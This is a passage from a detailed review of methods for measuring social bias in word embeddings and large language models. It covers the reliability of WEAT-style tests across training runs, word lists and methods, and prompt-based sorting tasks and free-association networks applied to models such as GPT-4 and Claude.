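| 8 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.29 |

The effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects is about five times the chance figure for lists of 25, so this argument does not cast doubt on it. The 1.06 for mathematics and the arts is only about twice the chance figure for lists of eight, and with lists that short, a medium effect size of 0.5 is very weak evidence of an association.

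### Associations that a low effect size can hide

Ethayarajh and colleagues were concerned that the score could indicate an association that does not exist. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) examines when a low score conceals an association, and reaches opposite conclusions about the score for a single word and the effect size for a whole test.

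If an unbiased word is defined as one with equal average cosines to both attribute lists, the association score s(w) is zero exactly when the word is unbiased. But the score's maximum depends on the attribute words. For one attribute word on each side, separated by an angle θ, the score cannot exceed 2 sin(θ / 2), which is 0.35 at 20 degrees and 0.68 at 40. A score of 0.1 may therefore indicate a fairly strong association in one embedding and a weak one in another.

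The effect size, d, has the same minimum and maximum in every embedding, but it can be zero when associations exist. Suppose *engineer* and *secretary* both score 0.10 towards *he*, and two other jobs score zero. If each target list contains one job from each pair, the lists have equal averages and d is zero. If all four jobs scored 0.10, d would be undefined, because the standard deviation would be zero. The effect size provably cannot detect a lean that all the target words share, a limitation the IAT also has.

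Their numerical example is less convincing than the theorems. Using BERT, a language model that produces contextual embeddings, they reported an effect size of 1.73 for *footballer* and *bishop* against *hairdresser* and *sociologist*. When they swapped in more strongly stereotyped jobs, *lawmaker* and *nurse*, they reported an effect size of almost exactly zero. This cannot be right if the scores are in the order they describe, because the effect size is always at least 1 when both words in one pair score above both words in the other.

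A stronger stereotype can produce a smaller effect size, d. If two male-leaning jobs score 0.10 and two female-leaning jobs score −0.10, d is 2. Raising one of the male-leaning jobs to 0.50 doubles the gap between the group averages, from 0.20 to 0.40, but lowers d to 1.63 because the scores within that group now differ.

As a remedy, Schröder and colleagues proposed a score called SAME. It scales each vector to length 1, divides s(w) by the distance between the averages of the two attribute lists, takes the absolute value, and averages the result over a single list of target words. The division makes scores comparable across embeddings, and the absolute value keeps associations in opposite directions from canceling. Two companion scores, the mean and the standard deviation of the signed values, distinguish a lean shared by all the words from differences between words.

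To test the scores against a known answer, the researchers trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences in which they controlled how often each of 258 occupations appeared with male or female pronouns. On average, the word scores accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in those frequencies, though the figure varied widely between versions. The result is the same for SAME and the WEAT's s(w), because with fixed attribute words they differ only by a constant factor. This is modest support for s(w), on which the WEAT is built, although BERT is a different kind of model from word2vec. When the researchers dropped half of the occupations at random, the WEAT's effect size moved by about 4 per cent of its range, compared with about 0.2 per cent for SAME.

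Schröder and colleagues also defend cosine similarity against Ethayarajh's group. Programs that sort documents or search for similar texts often use cosines directly, so associations in cosines matter there regardless of the underlying counts. Cosines also weight every word in a list equally, whereas inner products give more weight to words with longer vectors.

They accept a large effect size with a low p-value as proof of a stereotype, but not a small effect size as evidence that none exists. The frequency experiments weaken the first inference, because GloVe can produce a gap from word counts alone when the lists differ in frequency. By the same rule, the missing effect for young and old people's names in Google News is not evidence that the embeddings lack an age stereotype.

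## Repeated measurement with different words, corpora and training runs

Most published WEATs rest on one set of vectors and one set of word lists, so a reader cannot tell whether other vectors or other words would have given the same result. Psychologists check the reliability of a measure by testing people twice or by asking about the same thing in several ways. Researchers can repeat an embedding test in three similar ways:

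- They can retrain the vectors on the same text with another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. This is like testing a person twice.
- They can choose other words for the same concept, as a psychologist might write other questions on the same topic.
- They can score the same vectors with another formula, as two examiners might mark the same paper.

Ready-made vectors, like the ones in the *Science* paper, still have the first problem. They come from a single training run, so everyone who downloads them gets the same chance effects from that run.

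### Thirty-two training runs

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, made all three checks on gender associations. They trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on three corpora: the 2014 posts from the Reddit forums r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, and a collection of high-quality Wikipedia articles. With 32 seeds for each combination of method and corpus, they had 192 sets of vectors. They scored occupations, adjectives, 10,000 common words and finally each corpus's whole vocabulary against 23 gendered pairs such as *he* and *she*, using three formulas:

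- The cosine score is a word's cosine similarity to the male word minus its similarity to the female word. It equals the WEAT's association score with one attribute word on each side.
- The second is RIPA, the inner-product score that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed.
- The neighbourhood score looks at the 100 words nearest to the target. If 70 of them lean male and 30 lean female, the target scores 0.40.

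For each target word they made a table with a row for each gendered pair and a column for each seed, and computed an intraclass correlation (ICC). In simplified form,

ICC = variance between pairs / (variance between pairs + variance between seeds)

The ICC is 1 if retraining changes nothing, and by convention a value between 0.50 and 0.75 is moderate. Most words and most gendered pairs scored above 0.6 with all three formulas. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, one of the 10,000 common words (0.01 per cent) fell below 0.50. The share was ten times as high in the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words.

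An ICC of 0.6 means that about 40 per cent of the variation in a single run comes from the seed. Averaging over m runs raises the reliability to m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC), which is 0.88 for five runs.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can mislead, however, because its numerator is the variance between gendered pairs. A word gets a high ICC if its score depends heavily on which pair the researcher picks, but would get an ICC near zero if its true score were the same against every pair, even if retraining barely changed its measured score.

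Du and colleagues then used a regression to find what makes a word's score repeatable across seeds. The regression accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in the ICCs. Properties of the words, together with the choice of formula, accounted for 33 per cent, the training method for 18 and the corpus for one. The best predictor was how much a word's whole vector moved between runs, which is close to what the ICC measures. Common words and words with short vectors were more reliable. The figure for the training method is imprecise because the study compared only two methods and left each at its usual settings, with a window of 15 words for GloVe and five for skip-gram.

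### Agreement between formulas

The three formulas agreed poorly as measured by a second version of the ICC, and Du and colleagues concluded that the formulas may measure different aspects of gender bias. Yet the correlation was 0.92 between the cosine score and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine and neighbourhood scores, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood score.

The contradiction may come partly from differences in scale. This version of the ICC equals the average covariance between formulas divided by the average variance of their scores, so it falls when one formula produces scores on a larger scale than another. If three words score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with one formula and 1, 2 and 3 with another, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.20. Du and colleagues define agreement in terms of "normalised magnitude", but their published formula doesn't put the scores on a common scale. The high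 correlations are more relevant for ranking words by gender. They also fit Joseph and Morgan's finding that the choice of formula made little difference to how well vectors matched surveys.

### Ten ways to say male and female

The choice of gendered words matters much more. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 job titles in the Google News vectors against ten gendered pairs, including *she* and *he*, *Mary* and *John*, and *gal* and *guy*. They used each pair to classify the jobs as male or female, then measured agreement between the pairs using kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

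Kappa was 0.45 for the cosine score, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood score. With the first two scores, only about a quarter of the jobs leaned the same way against all ten pairs. In RIPA, *surgeon* leaned male against *he* and *she* but female against *man* and *woman*. Small changes in word form had similar effects. With the cosine score and the pair *he* and *she*, *surgeon* leaned male and *surgeons* leaned female. Replacing *gal* and *guy* with *Gal* and *Guy* reduced agreement to 0.03.

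Counting changes of direction makes a test look less stable than it is, since a tiny shift can move a nearly neutral job to the other side. But Zhang and colleagues also checked the size of the shifts and found that, with the cosine score, 69 per cent of switches from one word pair to another moved a job's score by more than 0.053, the standard deviation of the scores of 48,088 common words. Some of this movement cancels out in a full WEAT, as it does with shifts caused by word frequency.

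The angles between the word pairs' directions explain much of the disagreement. Each pair defines a direction in the vector space, from one word to the other, and the average cosine between two of the ten directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two directions 60 degrees apart would put a third of the words on opposite sides, which gives a kappa of about 0.33. The measured kappas are only a little higher. No pair differs in gender alone. For example, *gal* and *guy* are informal, and *Mary* and *John* appear in religious text.

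Averaging over many pairs removes most of this. Du and colleagues measured it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items in a test vary together, and found that most values reached 0.7, the usual minimum. For k items with an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 23 gendered pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. The average of 23 pairs gives a fairly reliable score for a word even though a single pair does not, so the two studies are compatible.

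Alpha for the WEAT's own target lists depended on the corpus. The eight mathematics words varied together in r/AskScience but much less in r/AskHistorians. The list includes *numbers* and *addition*, which historians probably use more often in phrases like "numbers of soldiers" and "in addition" than to write about arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each pair recovers known stereotypes. They used a 1974 questionnaire that lists traits such as *assertive* as desirable in men and *compassionate* as desirable in women. With the cosine score, agreement between the vectors and the questionnaire was 0.45 for *mother* and *father*, 0.35 for *she* and *he*, and 0.07 for *woman* and *man*. Agreement may be low partly because the questionnaire was decades old when the vectors appeared. But someone who tried only *woman* and *man* would have concluded that the vectors barely reflect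 these stereotypes.

### Borrowed word lists

Researchers often take their word lists from earlier work. Antoniak and Mimno (*Bad Seeds*, 2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier research on bias, most often from the *Science* paper or from Bolukbasi and colleagues, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences. Reuse makes results comparable, but two studies that use the same lists also share the lists' faults, so the second confirms the first less strongly than it seems to.

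Some word lists have obvious faults. One list for domestic work contained *mom* and *mum*, which guarantees a link with women. The surname lists for Black and White Americans both included *harris*. Antoniak and Mimno measured how well each pair of lists separates in the vector space, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93 in Wikipedia text, and the two surname lists scored 0.05.

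Antoniak and Mimno trained vectors on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography, then measured how closely several published lists of female words were associated with the unpleasant words from the *Science* paper. The lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely different ones in the history and biography reviews, so whether women seemed to have more unpleasant associations in one genre than in the other depended on the list.

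Baker Gillis (2021), in *Sexism in the Judiciary*, ran into the same problem with 6.7 million US court decisions. The career words from the *Science* paper, scored against Garg's gendered words, leaned towards men by 0.03, less than half the standard deviation of common words' gender scores (0.07). A subset of the career words leaned towards women by 0.013. Baker Gillis then built new lists from the 500 words in the decisions whose frequency differed most between sentences about men and sentences about women. Employment words now leaned towards men by 0.19, and family words towards women by 0.22. The selection nearly guarantees this result, since all the employment words came from the half of the list typical of sentences about men.

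Word choice matters less when people take the test. *The Good and the Bad* covers 13 IATs with more than 60,000 participants, in which 64 pleasant and unpleasant words gave similar measurement quality. Even IATs that showed only the category labels worked satisfactorily. A person taking an IAT knows from the instructions that *cancer* stands for the unpleasant category, but a WEAT has no instructions, so everything else people write about cancer also affects the score.

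### A longer list of names

The link of men with careers and women with family, the largest effect in the *Science* paper, was measured with only 16 names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* repeated the test with the same names and the LIWC dictionary's longer lists of words for work and family. Male names were again closer to work and female names to family. When the study replaced the 16 names with a much larger list of baby names from a website, the two groups hardly separated. Its null result for male and female names and emotion words also came from the longer list of names. With the original names, the male ones had been slightly more positive.

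The researchers published plots without effect sizes, so the size of the drop is unknown. One likely cause is noise. The psychologists chose familiar names, whereas a website's list of baby names probably includes rare ones, names that both sexes share and names that are also ordinary words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original male and female names differ by 0.10 in their average scores, with a standard deviation of 0.03 within each group. The WEAT effect size is then

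0.10 / √(0.05² + 0.03²) = 1.71

If the longer lists have the same gap but a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is

0.10 / √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.89

Noise alone can therefore halve an effect size. But the two groups lay close together in the plots, so the gap between the averages probably shrank as well. Either the rare names appeared in too few sentences for their vectors to pick up much, or writers link *John* and *Amy* with career and family more strongly than they do most male and female names. Repeating the test on only the more common baby names would help decide between these explanations, because the gap should return if rarity caused the drop. Until someone does this, the result supports an association with particular names. The IAT it matches used a similarly short list.

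### Other methods and vector sizes

Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained GloVe, word2vec and fastText three times each on a Wikipedia sample of 46 million words and ran eight tests from the *Science* paper. Rai and Awekar (2024), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, trained word2vec and fastText on the English Wikipedia of 2022 with seven vector sizes, from 20 to 1,000 numbers per word. The table gives the range of effect sizes over the three runs, and the average and standard deviation over the seven sizes. (Borah and colleagues label the fourth test as one of pleasantness, but the published figures beside it are those of the career and family test.)

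| Test | GloVe, three runs | word2vec, three runs | fastText, three runs | word2vec, seven sizes | fastText, seven sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.25 to 1.37 | 0.79 to 0.93 | 1.15 to 1.17 | 1.12 ± 0.55 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.45 to 1.49 | 1.62 to 1.68 | 1.64 to 1.65 | 1.52 ± 0.23 | 0.45 ± 0.14 |
| European American, African American names | 0.39 to 0.40 | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.76 ± 0.33 | −0.01 ± 0.12 |
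| Male, female names and career, family | 1.74 to 1.80 | 1.75 to 1.77 | 1.89 to 1.90 | 1.85 ± 0.04 | −0.49 ± 0.30 |
| Mathematics, arts | 1.10 to 1.16 | 0.25 to 0.49 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 1.40 ± 0.49 | −0.19 ± 0.18 |
| Science, arts | 1.22 to 1.28 | 0.29 to 0.42 | 1.08 to 1.09 | 1.26 ± 0.36 | −0.18 ± 0.27 |
| Mental, physical disease | 1.34 to 1.43 | 1.20 to 1.40 | −0.94 to −0.93 | 1.55 ± 0.11 | −0.15 ± 0.24 |
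| Young, old people's names | 0.87 to 1.16 | −0.04 to 0.06 | 0.80 to 0.83 | −0.02 ± 0.39 | 0.31 ± 0.29 |

Only the flower and instrument tests give a positive effect in every column. These are the two tests with 25 words in each target list, all ordinary nouns. Even their effects vary in size by a factor of two or more.

Retraining usually changes the results less than switching methods does, and less than the changes in the vectors might suggest. Two runs of word2vec or GloVe shared fewer than 60 per cent of a word's ten nearest neighbours, even after 30 passes through the text. FastText runs shared about 90 per cent and gave the steadiest effect sizes, but their result on diseases was the opposite of people's, by almost the same amount each time.

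The column for fastText with seven vector sizes is the most worrying, because fastText gave 1.89 for career and family in one study and an average of −0.49 in the other. Awekar worked on both studies. They used different amounts of text and different vector sizes, and Borah and colleagues also removed very common words such as *the* before training, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

The test on young and old people's names shows a clearer difference between the methods. GloVe produced the effect from a sample about two thousand times smaller than Google News, while word2vec produced almost no effect on any of the three corpora. The training method is therefore a more likely cause of the test's failure in Google News than the one Caliskan and colleagues proposed, which was rare names in a smaller corpus. Word2vec may miss a real association, or GloVe may create one from differences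 in word frequency, as it did in the experiments by Valentini and colleagues.

The effect for European American and African American names is positive in most columns but never near the 1.41 found on the Common Crawl. In word2vec it was 0.58 on Google News, about 0.6 on the Wikipedia sample and 0.76 on the whole Wikipedia. With 32 names in each list, chance alone typically produces an effect of 0.25. Borah and colleagues dropped words that appeared fewer than five times, which may have shortened their lists.

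Vector size had no uniform effect. The career and family result in word2vec hardly changed between 20 and 1,000 dimensions. The flower result in word2vec fell as vectors grew (r = −0.85), and a straight line fitted to the results implies an effect size of about 1.5 at 20 dimensions and below 0.2 at 1,000. With seven sizes, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be significant, and only three of the 16 correlations for static vectors did. Rai and Awekar trained one model per size, so their standard deviations also include variation between seeds. Borah and colleagues found that words' neighbours became more stable up to about 300 dimensions, and they recommend that size.

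### What a careful study reports

Antoniak and Mimno ask researchers to trace where a word list came from, check its words, compare it with alternative lists, and publish it with the reasons for each choice. Their own search showed the need for this, because some lists existed only in program code and they never found the complete list for one paper. Given these problems and the results on seeds and methods, a careful study reports the average and spread over several training runs, repeats the test with other lists and another training method, and includes word frequencies and the gap in cosine similarity alongside the effect size.

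*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) proposes that the words for a group should represent it unambiguously and carry no stereotyped association, which excludes *nurse* as a word for women. It also recommends checking how often each word occurs in the corpus under study. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (*Sociological Methodology*, 2026) proposes a reliability score for word lists. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that the bias scores of large language models vary between seeds and that averaging over seeds recovers the stable pattern.

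Extra training runs cannot make up for a short word list. The uncertainty in a list's average score is roughly

√(word spread² / number of words + seed spread² / number of runs)

In a hypothetical example where the spread is 0.04 between words and 0.01 between training runs, testing eight words in one run gives an uncertainty of 0.017. Using ten runs reduces it only to 0.014, while testing 32 words in one run reduces it to 0.012.

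## Association tests on contextual and large language models

Chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude run on large language models, which predict the next word from all the text before it and give a word a different vector in each sentence. A WEAT needs one vector per word, so it has to be adapted for these models. Researchers first adapted it to contextual vectors. Later they tested the models without using vectors, by asking them in plain English to sort words.

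### Sentences in place of words

A contextual model such as BERT starts with one fixed vector for each word, as word2vec does. It then passes the vectors of a whole sentence through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information from the other words into every vector. By the last layer, the insect *fly* and the verb *fly* have different vectors. Researchers computing a WEAT score must therefore choose a sentence to put each word in and a layer to take its vector from. The model splits rare names into fragments with a vector each, so researchers must also choose how to get a single vector for the name.

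May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in 2019. It puts each target and attribute word into nearly empty sentences such as "This is a rose", takes one vector per sentence and computes the WEAT effect size from those vectors. The sentences treat every word alike, but people seldom write them. Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, uses sentences that people did write. For each word it draws a random sentence from a collection of Reddit comments and takes the word's vector in that sentence, and from these vectors it computes an effect size. It repeats the draw thousands of times and averages the results:

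combined d = sum of (weight × d) / sum of weights

Each effect size is weighted by 1 divided by its variance, which is the sum of the uncertainty of that effect size and the variation between draws. In an invented example, one draw gives a d of 0.80 with a variance of 0.10 and another gives a d of 0.20 with a variance of 0.20, so the weights are 10 and 5 and the combined d is 0.60. The spread of the effect sizes also shows how much an association depends on the sentence.

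May and colleagues found some of the associations known from static vectors but not others, and they suspected that the test's assumptions did not always hold. Guo and Caliskan found human-like associations in all four models they tested, with the weakest in GPT-2, the newest of the four.

Rai and Awekar ran a similar template test on five sizes of BERT and three of ELMo, an earlier contextual model. The table gives the average and standard deviation over the sizes, next to the GloVe result from the *Science* paper. (Their text says that the scores run from −1 to 1, but several exceed 1, so they are presumably effect sizes.)

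| Test | GloVe | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.50 | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 1.21 ± 0.18 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.53 | 1.12 ± 0.33 | 1.69 ± 0.07 |
| European American, African American names | 1.41 | 0.68 ± 0.47 | 0.40 ± 0.29 |
| Male, female names and career, family | 1.81 | 0.22 ± 1.25 | 0.58 ± 0.39 |
| Mathematics, arts | 1.06 | 0.53 ± 0.44 | 0.75 ± 0.22 |
| Science, arts | 1.24 | 0.60 ± 0.43 | 0.65 ± 0.30 |
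| Mental, physical disease | 1.38 | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.88 |
| Young, old people's names | 1.21 | 0.23 ± 0.64 | 0.18 ± 0.49 |

All sixteen averages for the contextual models have the same sign as the human result, which was not true of fastText in the same study. But most are smaller than in GloVe, and the career and family effect, the largest in GloVe, varies so much between sizes of BERT that its average is not very informative.

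A contextual model can also contradict static vectors. Charlesworth and colleagues sorted 100 character traits by whether each lay closer to labels for men or women and for White or Black people. In the Common Crawl GloVe vectors, 59 per cent of the traits were associated with White men and 30 per cent with White women. For BERT, the researchers built 5,184 sentences from templates and group labels. Depending on how they built them, 26 to 35 per cent of the traits were associated with White men and 45 to 61 per cent with White women. Static vectors trained on Wikipedia also favoured White men, so the reversal probably comes from the type of model more than from the corpus. No external data show which group is really more *honest*, for example, so there is no independent way to decide which result is better.

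### A sorting task in a prompt

Developers of the largest models seldom let outsiders see the vectors, and after the initial training on text they train the models further to avoid offensive answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) divides the tests researchers now use on such models into word association, text generation and decision-making. The best-known word association test comes from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

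Their prompt gives the model two names, such as *Julia* and *Ben*, and a shuffled list of words. The model has to write one of the names after each word. Jessica (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, reprints a version whose list includes *home*, *parents*, *wedding*, *relatives* and *management*. The score is

score = share of Julia's words that are family words + share of Ben's words that are career words − 1

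The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. If the list has seven family words and seven career words, and Julia gets three family words and one career word while Ben gets the rest, the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The paper's worked example uses the same assignment but gives 0.29, because it divides both times by seven, the number of words of each kind. The two versions agree only when each name receives half of the list.

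Bai and colleagues tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, and Alpaca, a small model derived from Llama. They took 21 stereotypes from published IATs: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health. Across 33,600 prompts, the average score was well above zero (p < 0.001).

In one response to the race prompt, GPT-4 wrote *white* after all eight pleasant words and *black* after all eight unpleasant ones. In a response to the school-subjects prompt, it assigned five of the seven humanities subjects to *girl* and five of the seven sciences to *boy*, which gives a score of 0.43.

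GPT-4 showed little of this bias when asked directly. On a benchmark of ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people had not tried hard enough, it chose the equivalent of "not enough information" 98 per cent of the time. On 70 yes-or-no decisions about people whose gender, race or age was stated, it answered yes between 88 and 91 per cent of the time for every group. Bai and colleagues compare this pattern to that of people who hold egalitarian beliefs but still show a bias on the IAT.

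The comparison is flawed because the two kinds of test differ in more than directness: the benchmark offers a neutral answer, while the sorting task does not. This difference may explain part of the contrast between what GPT-4 states and what it associates. The researchers' data are consistent with this. GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people. Adding "neither" to the sorting task's options would be an easy way to test this.

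### Colour words, surnames and repeated rounds

The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives separate scores for each model and stereotype, each averaged over 50 runs. The researchers ran a pilot in the winter of 2023–24 and a larger replication in the spring.

| Stereotype | Eight models, replication | GPT-4, pilot | GPT-4, replication |
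|---|---|---|---|
| Dark and light skin | 0.781 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| *Black* and *white*, pleasantness | 0.705 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Disability | 0.631 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Old age | 0.424 | 0.966 | 0.675 |
| Women and family, men and career | 0.357 | 0.545 | 0.762 |
| Men and science | 0.304 | 0.302 | 0.683 |
| Black and White surnames, pleasantness | −0.027 | 0.321 | −0.003 |
| Hispanic and White surnames, pleasantness | −0.023 | 0.892 | −0.002 |
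| Arab or Muslim names, pleasantness | −0.105 | 0.560 | −1.000 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.117 | −0.566 | −0.126 |

The strongest results on race come from *black*, *white*, *dark* and *light*, which are also words for colours. Writers call moods, weather and prospects dark or bright without referring to skin, and a model could sort the list by those uses. The effect for people's names, which made the *Science* paper famous, is missing, but this is poor evidence that it has gone, because the lists used surnames such as *Johnson* for Black Americans, which many White Americans also have.

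The two rounds also produced very different scores. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names fell from 0.892 to zero, and its score for Arab names went from a clear stereotype to the most extreme score in the opposite direction. OpenAI could have changed GPT-4 between rounds, but Llama 2's released weights do not change, and its largest version fell from 0.952 to 0.020 on the link between Black people and guilt. With 50 runs per score, chance cannot explain a drop of that size, so the prompts, the words or the settings must have differed. Retraining word vectors with a new seed almost never changed a WEAT score this much.

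GPT-4's scores for Black and Hispanic surnames in the replication are also odd because their confidence intervals run only from about −0.003 to −0.002, which implies nearly the same result in all 50 runs. The scores would vary more if the model had chosen separately for each word. Either its answers followed a fixed, even pattern, or the scoring program returned a neutral value by default.

Refusals also complicate the averages. The journal article states that no model refused the word test, but the preprint's tables have gaps attributed to refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model has gaps for six of the 21 stereotypes. The published averages can be reproduced only by counting each gap as zero, which scores a refusal as an unbiased answer.

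Bai and colleagues count 19 of the 21 stereotypes as showing a bias. One of the 19, sexual orientation, favoured gay people, and the replication alone yielded 15 in the expected direction, which is still far more than chance would produce. The stereotypes that hold across most of the larger models, such as disability, age, career and science, are fair evidence that models trained on text reproduce familiar stereotypes when they have to choose.

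### From sorted words to decisions

The researchers also tested whether the associations affect a model's recommendations. GPT-4 wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then had to suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Across all models and stereotypes, the recommendations disadvantaged the stereotyped group more often than the 50 per cent expected of an unbiased model (p < 0.001), though these biases were weaker than those in the sorting task.

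Higher scores on the sorting task went with more biased decisions. For each additional point on the scale from −1 to 1, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of 2.68, which would raise an even chance to about 73 per cent. (The researchers describe 2.68 as the rise in the chance, but their regression estimates odds.) However, they put both tasks into one prompt to pair the scores, so GPT-4 made its decision with its own sorted list in the prompt. A list that paired Julia with weddings could have led directly to the matching recommendation. Running the tasks in separate sessions and comparing the results across stereotypes would prevent the list from influencing the decision.

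### Free associations from people and models

The sorting task has no human counterpart, since nobody measured people with the same score. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) solved this problem by starting from a task that both people and models can do. In the Small World of Words project, volunteers read a cue word and gave the first three words that came to mind, with 100 people responding to each of about 12,000 cues. Before the 2025 paper, another project had given each of the same cues 100 times to three models, Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku.

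The researchers turned each set of answers into a network in which every word is a point and every common answer is a link, weighted by how often it occurred. They then simulated how thinking of one word brings up another by placing "activation" on a word such as *woman* and letting it spread. At each step, a word keeps half of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours in proportion to the weights.

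Suppose, with invented weights, that *woman* links to *nurse* (30) and *doctor* (10), while *man* links to *soldier* (20) and *doctor* (20). If *woman* starts with 100 units of activation and passes on 50 in the first step, in proportion to the weights, *doctor* receives 12.5. If *man* starts with the 100 units instead, *doctor* receives 25. After many steps, the activation of *doctor* measures how strongly it is linked to each starting word in the network, both directly and indirectly.

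The gender test used five pairs of starting words, such as *mother* and *father*, and 50 adjectives that earlier research had classed as stereotypically female (*nurturing*, *polite*) or male (*assertive*, *reckless*). People and all three models showed the stereotype. It was strongest in people and weakest in Mistral, and only people showed it about equally for both sexes. The test used the same measure for people and models, so the sizes of their effects can be compared, which is usually not possible.

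On other topics the models departed from people:

- People's networks tied *muslim* and *atheist* to unpleasant words and *christian* and *buddhist* to pleasant ones. All three models placed *muslim* more favourably and *buddhist* less favourably than people did.
- *African* was the most negative ethnic label for people and stood low in every model, but *european*, which people favoured most, did not come top in any of them.
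- People showed almost no difference between sexual orientations. The models did, and Llama 3 favoured *gay* and *lesbian* over *bisexual*.

Abramski and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove biases may have pushed some of them past neutral. That is plausible for *muslim*, but testing it would require networks from the same models before those efforts, which the study does not have.

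Some of the difference probably comes from how the networks were built. A hundred answers from one model are more repetitive than answers from a hundred people, and the researchers deleted any link that occurred only once. Haiku's network had an average of eight links per word, compared with 26 in the human network. Each spelling also has only one point in the network, so the geometric and sexual-orientation meanings of *straight* are combined.

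The result on American politics depends on how the researchers rescaled the activations, which they had to do so that well-connected words did not dominate the comparison. Under one of the two usual methods, people showed more of every emotion towards Republicans, including both joy and sadness. Under the other, people showed more anger and disgust towards Republicans and more trust towards Democrats, while Llama 3 showed the reverse on all eight emotions. The researchers chose the second method because it fitted a theory of emotions. That choice may be right, but a disagreement between people and models that appears under only one method, chosen for that reason, deserves little weight. For gender and for the ethnic and religious labels, both methods gave the same patterns.

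### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and developers increasingly switch this on by default. Most psychologists think the IAT leaves little room for deliberation, so it matters what happens to the scores when a model does something like deliberating. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the sorting task with and without reasoning. They kept the 15 stereotypes that had worked in the replication by Bai's group and ran each 50 times per model and condition.

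The table compares their results with those of older models from the same companies. The figures for the older models are averages of the preprint's scores over the same 15 stereotypes.

| Family | Older model | Newer model, no reasoning | Newer model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4: 0.55 | GPT-4.1: 0.41 | o3: 0.13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus: 0.58 | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.59 | Claude Opus 4.1: 0.18 |
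| Google | – | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.52 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.49 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 0.34 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.46 | Llama 3.3 70B: 0.46 |

Without reasoning, newer models did not reliably score lower than older ones. Only OpenAI's did, and its drop may be partly due to how the stereotypes were selected, since those chosen for high scores in one round tend to score lower in the next. With reasoning, the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models fell by more than two thirds, while those of the Google and Meta models hardly changed.

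The comparison for Anthropic's model is the cleanest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they compared two models that also differ in their training. Llama 3.3 has no reasoning switch, so they prompted it to think step by step. The lack of an effect there may only mean that this instruction is a weak substitute for built-in reasoning.

The drop was largest for the link between Black people and guilt and next largest for career and family. It was smallest for skin tone, where *dark* and *light* have innocent meanings. This pattern suggests that reasoning lowers the score where the model can identify a stereotype as such in the text it generates.

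A second experiment, using words unrelated to social groups, supports that reading. Some words are neutral in themselves but tend to appear with pleasant or unpleasant ones, as in *restore peace* and *cause damage*. Psychologists had found that people rate such words as neutral but still respond to them as pleasant or unpleasant on an indirect test. Apsel and Jones had the models label pleasant and unpleasant words with *provide*, *gain*, *guarantee* and *restore* on one side and *cause*, *commit*, *peddle* and *ease* on the other.

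Models without reasoning paired words that usually appear in positive contexts with pleasant words more often than chance (p < 0.0001), though the effect was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations across runs. Reasoning did not significantly reduce it (p = 0.31). The result helps show whether models absorb human associations because developers have no reason to train a model not to link *cause* with harm. The link most likely comes from the training text.

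The claim that the models rate these words as neutral when asked is weaker. With only four words on each side, a difference had to be very large to reach significance. All four models' differences had the same sign, and Claude's was about two standard deviations. Its published t-value of 2.78 with six degrees of freedom would normally give a p-value of about 0.03, although the paper reports 0.069. The contrast between direct ratings and associations, which is clear in people, is not established in these models.

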